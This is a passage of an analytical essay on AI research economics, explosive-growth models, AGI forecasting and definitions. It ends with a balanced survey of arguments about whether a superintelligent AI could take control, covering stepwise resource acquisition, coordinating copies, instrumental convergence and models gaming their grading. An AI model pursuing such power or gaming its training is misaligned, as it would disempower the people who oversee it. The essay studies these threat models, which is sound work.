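When the elasticity is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula breaks down, but as the elasticity approaches 1, output approaches the square root of C × K. C, K and Y all start at 1. Keeping K at 1 and increasing only the amount of thinking gives these results:

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
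|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no limit |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the first tenfold increase in thinking brings nearly all the benefit that more thinking can bring. If the elasticity is 2, a hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies output by thirty. Model 2 corresponds roughly to an elasticity below 1, and Model 1 to an elasticity well above 1.

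The weights of 0.5 are the shares of spending that go to each input at the start, and they are roughly right for AI research. Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI research, cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research in 2024, so about 41% went to thinking.

For the whole economy, someone who agrees with Vinding might give thinking a weight of only 0.2. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises output to about 1.25 times its original level, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it almost no further. At an elasticity of 2, the same increases raise output to 7.8 and 433 times its original level. The commenter was therefore right that thinking can have a modest share and still produce explosive growth, because a small share caps the gains only if the elasticity is below 1.

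The table also keeps K fixed, which real companies don't. If K triples while thinking rises a hundredfold, output at an elasticity of 0.5 is 5.83 instead of 1.98, almost three times as much. When thinking is abundant and substitution is hard, progress depends mostly on how fast the scarce input grows.

### Estimates for AI research

The elasticity matters a great deal in AI research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments. If thinking can substitute for computing power, AI could improve AI without waiting for more chips, and an intelligence explosion could happen through software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity, but noted that inputs in other parts of the economy are often hard to substitute for one another.

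In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace staff with computing. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily make this substitution will buy much more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how strongly computing per employee followed the price ratio. Their estimated elasticity of 2.58 would make a software-driven intelligence explosion at least possible.

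They then changed one assumption to reflect that researchers might need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which keep growing. Although a unit of computing became much cheaper over the decade, the cost of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. When they counted experiments instead of raw computing, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for wheels and frames.

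If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows a software explosion only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would cause one on their own. They consider this fairly implausible, so their two estimates lead to opposite forecasts.

The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used to train models. This weakens the second estimate in particular, because the training figure then appears on both sides of the equation and only differences in headcount inform the result. The assumption may also be badly wrong. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff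 and colleagues, 2026). Whitfill and Wu report that their results held up in every check, but the 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

The elasticity might not be constant either. Whitfill has suggested that it could fall over time, in which case an explosion might run for a while and then fade. At a very low elasticity, such as two-thirds, unlimited thinking can at most quadruple output. The formula treats both inputs alike, so unlimited computing could at most quadruple it too. A company with today's researchers and one abacus would then make progress a quarter as fast as today's companies, which is absurd. Substitution may be hard near today's mix of staff and chips, but the elasticity can't be this low at every mix.

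Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could be faster. In its analysis, AI's improvements to AI software could outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the first systems able to automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months. The fixed supply of computing for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model are obstacles, but the paper argues that there are plausible ways around both.

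### A threshold that companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the elasticity between thinking and computing. Their co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, and they call the earlier findings inconclusive. They ask how much more productive AI research becomes when the AI models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, progress speeds up by itself, with no extra staff or chips, if:

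return to research × productivity gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms corresponds to about 6.5 index points, so the productivity gain has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

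The best evidence they found falls short of the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that were accurate and the whole gain came over those 16 points, it would be 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, cites a lower self-reported gain of about twofold, or roughly 4% per point, and advises great caution with both figures.

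The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year across all stages of training. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a real fourfold gain would exceed it. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

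Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing at all, efficiency would only double, which is also the limit the table gives for an elasticity of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a related problem in which AI research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Running AI researchers more cheaply then helps less and less unless the set of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. The model leaves out the supply of computing for experiments.

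An acceleration could also stay narrow. Improving algorithms draws on skills such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly, while the wider economy needs many skills whose results are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider a rapid acceleration in the narrow skills more likely in the near term than a general one, so evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't by itself support a forecast of explosive economic growth.

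### When tests take time

Cheap thinking also does nothing to speed up an experiment that takes a month. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as choosing which hypothesis to test next. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, supposes that a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks at random. A random pick pays off with probability r, the share of candidates that are any good. The chance that the next test succeeds is b + (1 − b)r, so a better researcher (b₁) beats a worse one (b₂) by this factor:

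speed-up = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] ÷ [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

If an AI has a b of 0.9 and an ordinary researcher has a b of 0.1, the speed-up is 0.91 ÷ 0.19, or 4.8, when one candidate in ten is good, and 0.901 ÷ 0.109, or 8.3, when one in a hundred is. The speed-up never exceeds b₁ ÷ b₂, which is 9 here, however rare good candidates become.

Suppose one candidate in a hundred is good, a project needs ten successes one after another, and each test takes a month. The ordinary researcher needs about 92 months and the AI about 11. Someone who always picked a good candidate would still need ten. If each test took a minute, the researcher would need about 92 minutes and the AI about 11.

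Luuk also ran a simulation in which confirming one hypothesis makes others available to test. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. In some versions, a few important steps also needed authorisation, which took much longer than an ordinary test.

| Setting | Time, ordinary researcher (0.1) | Time, AI (0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added dead ends | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
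| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Better choices save little time when few candidates are dead ends and a great deal when most are, though the work can still be slow even then. The need for authorisation reduces the AI's advantage because the AI wastes so little time elsewhere. Luuk uses these results in a wider argument about the conditions for a rapid AI takeover.

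The ceiling of 9 depends on the assumption that the ordinary researcher has a b of 0.1, but nobody has measured b for human scientists. With a b of 0.009, the ceiling would be 100, and in Luuk's digital setting the AI was 54 times as fast as a researcher with that b.

The simulation also leaves out several ways in which intelligence could help. Every test takes the same amount of time, so a clever agent can't invent a better instrument or learn about many hypotheses from one experiment. It also can't settle anything by reasoning alone, as a mathematician does. Luuk acknowledges these gaps and answers that new instruments need testing too. He also leaves out competition between developers.

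The elasticity depends partly on tests happening one at a time. If the ordinary researcher in the example ran ten independent tests side by side each month, at least one would succeed in 68% of months, and the project would take about 15 months instead of 92. Extra equipment can make up for poor choices within a step, but neither equipment nor intelligence removes the wait between steps that depend on one another.

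Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed more limits of this kind in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some questions need data that nobody has, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, institutions and habits slow things down, and physical laws set absolute limits. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, because intelligence would get round many of these limits over time. Luuk's fixed testing time excludes that possibility. Amodei's tenfold speedup was an informed guess, and its closeness to Luuk's ceiling of nine is a coincidence.

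Since then Amodei has paid more attention to AI improving itself. In 2025 he wrote that AI systems that help make smarter ones could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its next generation on its own. Later that year he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cited in support of shared safeguards. Amodei's list of limits still applies to medicine, but it applies much less well to software.

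### The record up to December 2026

In March 2023 Vinding added to his post that he expected improvement in large AI models to slow within a few years, for three reasons. If training costs kept growing at the same rate, by about 2026 a single training run would cost more than US GDP. Memory chips were improving much more slowly than the models' memory requirements were growing. High-quality training text would probably run out before 2026.

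So far the forecast looks wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

Part of the expected slowdown did happen. AI companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Pretraining had become a bottleneck, or at least a slow way to improve models, and OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later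 stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length.

Pretraining then sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The jump is not yet good evidence that AI is improving itself. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The measurement uses a small set of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points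 out that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining.

Direct comparisons with human researchers are better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of how well its models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own models, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging. If research needs both kinds of work and neither can replace the other, debugging will limit how fast research goes. METR warns that tasks in AI research benchmarks often differ from work on the most advanced models.

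None of these comparisons measures the elasticity itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could, in which a company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if computing power strictly limited AI research, the research could still move quickly for as long as that growth lasted. The growth depends on money, electricity and local consent, and opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

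The wider economy has barely changed. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.3% for the year, close to the average of the 2010s. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

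Vinding's forecast for the economy has therefore held up much better than his forecast for AI. That fits Model 2, but it is only weak evidence against Model 1, because AI models have only recently begun to make better research decisions than human researchers. If AI systems outperform people at most research and world growth still stays near 3% for several more years, Model 1 will be very hard to defend. If growth climbs past the rates of the 1960s while populations stagnate, defenders of Model 2 will need a new explanation.

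## Writing forecasts about general intelligence

Vinding's economic forecast is easy to check because statisticians publish growth figures every year. There is no such figure for general intelligence, so a forecast of AGI can't turn out right or wrong unless the forecaster has said what would count as AGI. Surveys show that experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

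*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports predictions that 2,778 AI researchers made in the autumn of 2023. Respondents answered two questions about human-level AI. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

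| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The dates, which average 1,714 individual forecasts for tasks and 774 for occupations, are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. A consistent forecaster would expect full automation of occupations no later than full automation of tasks.

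Earlier surveys had the same gap. In 2022, the forecast dates were 2060 for machines managing every task and 2164 for the automation of all occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to manage every task in about 45 years and all occupations to be automated in 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ, but they list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made the automation of all occupations seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured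 physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or forecast when machines would be adopted despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

The last two explanations match the two meanings of intelligence. The word "task" suggests a problem on a test, while "occupation" suggests a body, customers and an employer. Some respondents may have given one date for cognitive ability and another for what machines would achieve with it. We can't confirm this from the survey, because nobody asked respondents what they had pictured.

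Wording alone can change survey forecasts a lot. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents when the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely the event was within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away when they asked for years and 34 years away when they asked for probabilities. Both groups were asked about the same event, so different beliefs about AI can't easily explain the gap.

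Narrow questions at least make it possible to find mistakes in forecasts. The same researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics by 2050, and they expected a machine to be able to wire a new house ten years before that. AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in 2026.

### What people now mean by AGI

Some definitions of AGI concern cognitive performance, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. A system could meet that definition without ever doing a job.

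Others concern economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, uses a definition of this kind, and so did its contract with Microsoft. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the contract described AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is ambiguous here. Suppose desk work makes up 40% of working hours but 55% of wages. An AI that beats people at all desk work and nothing else would be AGI if we count wages but not hours.

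*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used a more exact version. Machines together had to be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

A third kind of definition is based on profit. According to press reports from late 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed to treat AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit. Profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what the AI can do. A company with no rivals might therefore reach the threshold with a mediocre model, while a company that gave its model away would miss it however capable the model was.

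The contract's definition of AGI mattered because Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached it. In April 2026 the companies scrapped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a licence until 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, however far the technology advances. With billions of dollars at stake, both companies preferred fixed dates to terms that depended on how AGI was defined.

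The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, avoids the term AGI for one of its main milestones. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines again. The milestone is defined by achievement in one job, which makes it much clearer than AGI. But companies will rarely face that exact choice, so someone will have to guess what they would do.

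### Two surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with very good records at predicting events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI, defined as an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
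- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it won't rise as professionals start using AI. AGI will have arrived when more than half of the panel's members agree that it has.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Both years are easy to misread because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone with exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

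Having a panel judge the outcome guarantees an answer, but respondents then have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising an earlier report after an error involving this kind of question.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, where the survey originated.

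| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The 39% is the share of adults who expect the discovery, not the probability that it will happen. The share is also not very stable. It rose to 44% when pollsters repeated the survey in September, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

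The survey's best feature is that it measured different beliefs separately. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers asked about AI's capabilities, its adoption, how independently it would work, how much time it would save and how easily displaced workers would find new jobs. They then put each person's answers into an economic model. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap in implied growth. The two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

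Anthropic's staff see the newest models first, but they also work for a company that sells them. The question about discoveries can't show which group is right, because it doesn't specify who would judge the answer. The Nobel committees often wait decades before honouring a discovery, so in 2030 people could still disagree about whether AI was able to make one that deserved the prize.

### A template for the question

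A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by settling the details in advance:

1. Name the system. It could be a single model, a model with the software around it, or all the world's AI systems together.
2. List the tasks, the share of them the system must complete, and the people it must match. Fix the human standard to a particular year.
3. State which tools and access the system gets, including accounts, permissions and any physical equipment.
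4. Set a maximum cost and a maximum amount of human supervision.
5. Name the judge, and decide what happens if nobody runs the test.
6. Give the date by which the event must happen, and a later date by which the judge must report.
7. Ask separately whether the system can do the tasks under test conditions (ability), whether it has done them in ordinary use (achievement), and whether some measure of the world has changed by a stated amount (effect).

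### "AGI by 2030?" as three questions

Here is one way to split the question up.

- Ability: by the end of 2030, will an AI system on public sale do at least as well as the median professional in each of 20 desk occupations? An independent testing body chooses the occupations and writes secret problems. It pays 50 professionals in each occupation to attempt them without AI. The system gets the same documents, software and eight-hour limit, with no human help, and may cost up to five times as much as a person.
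- Achievement: by the end of 2030, will such a system have filled a vacant job for six months in at least 16 of those occupations? Employers give it the accounts and permissions of a new employee and at most an hour of supervision a week. It must cost no more than the employee would. Assessors who don't know who did the work compare it with a typical employee's.
- Effect: will the US economy grow by more than 5% a year on average, after inflation, over 2028, 2029 and 2030? The judge is the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis, using the figures it has published by the end of March 2031.

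If nobody runs the tests or the job trials, the forecaster should record those questions as void and not count them as a "no".

The effect question averages growth over three years because US growth reached about 6% in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* puts 2025 growth at 2.2%, so an average above 5% would be a big change. Another threshold could come from the most extreme of Anthropic's economic scenarios. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that in this scenario the US economy reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices, which is 32.4% larger than it would be without AI. The dollar figure is the better threshold because nobody can observe what the economy would have been without AI.

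Suppose a cautious forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that a system passes the tests. If one does, she sees a 40% chance that it also succeeds in the jobs, since it would have to learn each employer's habits and remember them for months. If none passes, the chance is 2%. Her overall probability for the achievement question is:

0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.34

She gives fast growth a 12% chance if a system succeeds in the jobs and a 1% chance otherwise. Factories, building permits and medical trials would still take time, and a success in the middle of 2030 would come too late to affect most of the three years. Her forecast for the effect question is therefore about 5% (0.34 × 0.12 + 0.66 × 0.01).

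A bolder forecaster agrees with her about the tests but puts the later steps at 80% instead of 40% and 50% instead of 12%.

| | Ability | Achievement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 85% | 34% | 5% |
| Bolder forecaster | 85% | 68% | 34% |

The probabilities are invented, but each row is consistent. If asked only about "AGI by 2030", the cautious forecaster could honestly answer 85%, 34% or 5%. Both forecasters could say 34% and seem to agree while one was thinking about jobs and the other about economic growth.

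With separate questions, events can also provide evidence for or against each view. Suppose a system passes the tests but no system succeeds in the jobs. The cautious forecaster gave this outcome a 51% chance (0.85 × 0.60), and the bolder one gave it 17% (0.85 × 0.20). That outcome would be three times as likely on the cautious view, which is a good reason to move towards that view.

Forecasters can consistently give a higher probability to an effect of AI than to an ability. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that the impact would be at least as large as electricity's, while the median expert's answers about AGI imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. Both forecasts can be right because AI could change society as much as electricity did without beating nearly every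 professional at their own job. One probability has to be at least as high as another only when one event guarantees the other, as with the forecasts for every task and every occupation.

### Where forecasts go wrong

Passing a benchmark and reaching AGI are separate events, though people often treat them as the same. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030, about twenty years before the same panel's date for AGI. Experts also expected that the longest such task AI could complete at the end of 2026 would take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in METR's results on 8 May, before the survey closed. That result is a good reason to expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks before 2030, but a weaker reason to expect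 AGI sooner, because AGI would also have to do law, management and every other desk job.

Others change the definition after the fact. A sceptic can add a requirement each time AI meets the last one, and an enthusiast can relax the requirements. For example, on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order applies the new name to the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which seems to cover spam filters. By this standard, a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 would have come true with the order, without any change in the technology.

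The remedy is to publish the full definition with the forecast and not change it afterward. If the definition turns out to be bad, the forecaster can write a new question and still report the result of the old one. Definitions can shift even in careful documents. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's results describes AGI as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is not the standard the institute gave its panel.

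Forecasts from different surveys can also share a date by coincidence. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues and the superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute both gave 2047. But the researchers were predicting machines that could do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The superforecasters were predicting a system that could do most desk work at up to five times the cost of human labor, and their date assumes that such a system arrives before 2100.

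Some forecasts don't specify any event, so nobody can say what would count as their being wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal extraction to all technology and then to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### The case for one short word

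Voters and lawmakers can't remember a page of conditions. A short word lets people discuss a subject before they agree on its details. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and a call to ban systems that pass tests in 20 desk occupations would have attracted less attention. Fisher and Severini deliberately define AGI loosely, as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and this doesn't weaken their argument.

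That argument also challenges the method here. They think people disagree about whether AGI would transform society mainly because they hold different views of how technology changes history, and that more technical detail won't resolve this. This may well be true of the cautious and the bolder forecaster, who agree about what AI will be able to do. Splitting the question won't make them agree about the rest, but it shows them where they differ and which results should change their minds.

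A common word becomes harmful when something depends on exactly what it covers. If Congress passed Sanders's ban with the definition in Trump's order, for example, it would outlaw spam filters. The order has already caused some confusion. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on the same government web pages, while California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "superintelligence" for frontier models near or past the high bar the word used to imply.

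Lawmakers can keep the short word in a bill's title and put testable conditions in its text. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. A useful definition would have to specify whether a system qualifies by its test results, by the work it does or by its effects.

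## Assessing whether a very intelligent AI could take control

A law that defined superintelligence by test results would suit people who think cognitive ability itself is the danger and expect a capable enough AI to get whatever else it needs. Others think the danger comes from what people let an AI do, and would rather regulate that. The two groups disagree about whether, and how quickly, an AI could use its cognitive ability to gain the ability to act.

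Losing control to AI could take several forms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but never regain their influence over the future. AI could disempower people without killing anyone, so evidence that extinction would be hard to cause is only weak evidence that disempowerment would be.

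### The argument that intelligence obtains the rest

In this argument, a new AI starts with no money, hands or friends. But people get such things largely by thinking. They earn money through skilled work, win allies by working out what others want, and buy or design the tools they lack. An AI that did all this far better than any person might need little more than a way to exchange messages with the outside world. It could then improve its position step by step, like the expert who starts in the bare position and finds a way into the well-equipped one.

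Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds that the AI does not need to be good at everything at first. One of the six superpowers the book lists is skill at improving intelligence, and an AI with that skill could use it to acquire the other five. A lead in AI research alone could then become a lead in hacking, persuasion and technology.

The argument that a very intelligent AI could take control is stronger if many copies of it can run at once. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run many copies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei put the number in the millions. Human conspirators have to find and trust one another, and in a group of thousands somebody would probably reveal the plan. Copies of one model might cooperate without persuasion, though nobody knows whether copies with different tasks would pursue a common goal.

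Yudkowsky and Soares make the most uncompromising case that a superhuman AI would take control in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't claim to know how it would do so. They compare it to a strong chess program, which you can predict will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. On this view, finding a flaw in one takeover scenario is little comfort, because an AI that plans better than we do would have chosen a different plan.

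The chess comparison is fair about skill, but in chess both sides start with the same pieces. A strong program can beat an ordinary player even if it starts without its queen, but it can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. So it matters what resources an AI starts with and whether its situation lets it gain more. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. It considers a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics, since any limit on such a mind would also apply to every less capable one.

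A takeover also requires a motive. The usual argument that an AI would have one is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any goal. Tarsney points out that a destroyed agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, and that resources and information would help an agent do either. He thinks the idea contains some truth, but he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train such tendencies out. Other philosophers are more sceptical, including J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney cites. Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them.

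Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gives a reason for concern that is closer to current practice. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He knows these methods well, so his warning deserves attention. But his reason mostly concerns what an AI would aim at, and a takeover also depends on whether it could achieve that aim.

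### The case that power comes from outside the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the best-known opposing case in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, which they count as "normal", and they reject the idea that AI is like a separate species.

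Narayanan and Kapoor split "intelligence" into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In *AI as Normal Technology* they attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence, much as Vinding does. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, finds the main disagreement in a diagram of two paths from better AI to loss of control. On the superintelligence view, a more capable model more or less inevitably becomes a more powerful one, so the main task is to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene earlier, at the step from capability to power.

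They also doubt that extra cognitive ability would help much with many of the relevant tasks. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists reasons why people fall short. In chess they can't calculate enough, which a computer easily fixes. In writing the task itself sets the limit, and in medical research the limit is missing knowledge. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. The 2025 essay predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it is right about persuasion, an AI would find it much harder to win the allies it needs. Testing the prediction on each new model would be more useful than arguing about it.

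Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate their thesis that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which leaves many points at which to intervene. They write that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The word "should" matters because some of these limits depend on people's decisions. Nobody can decide to lift the limit set by the speed at which cells grow, but a company that requires its AI to ask before spending money can drop that rule.

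In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects of AI to unfold over decades, because so much has to go right before a business gets something useful out of it. That is a good argument about the economy but a much weaker one about takeover, because an AI acting against its operators would be an attacker, and attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about human attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Their reassurance about misuse depends instead on whether new abilities help attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

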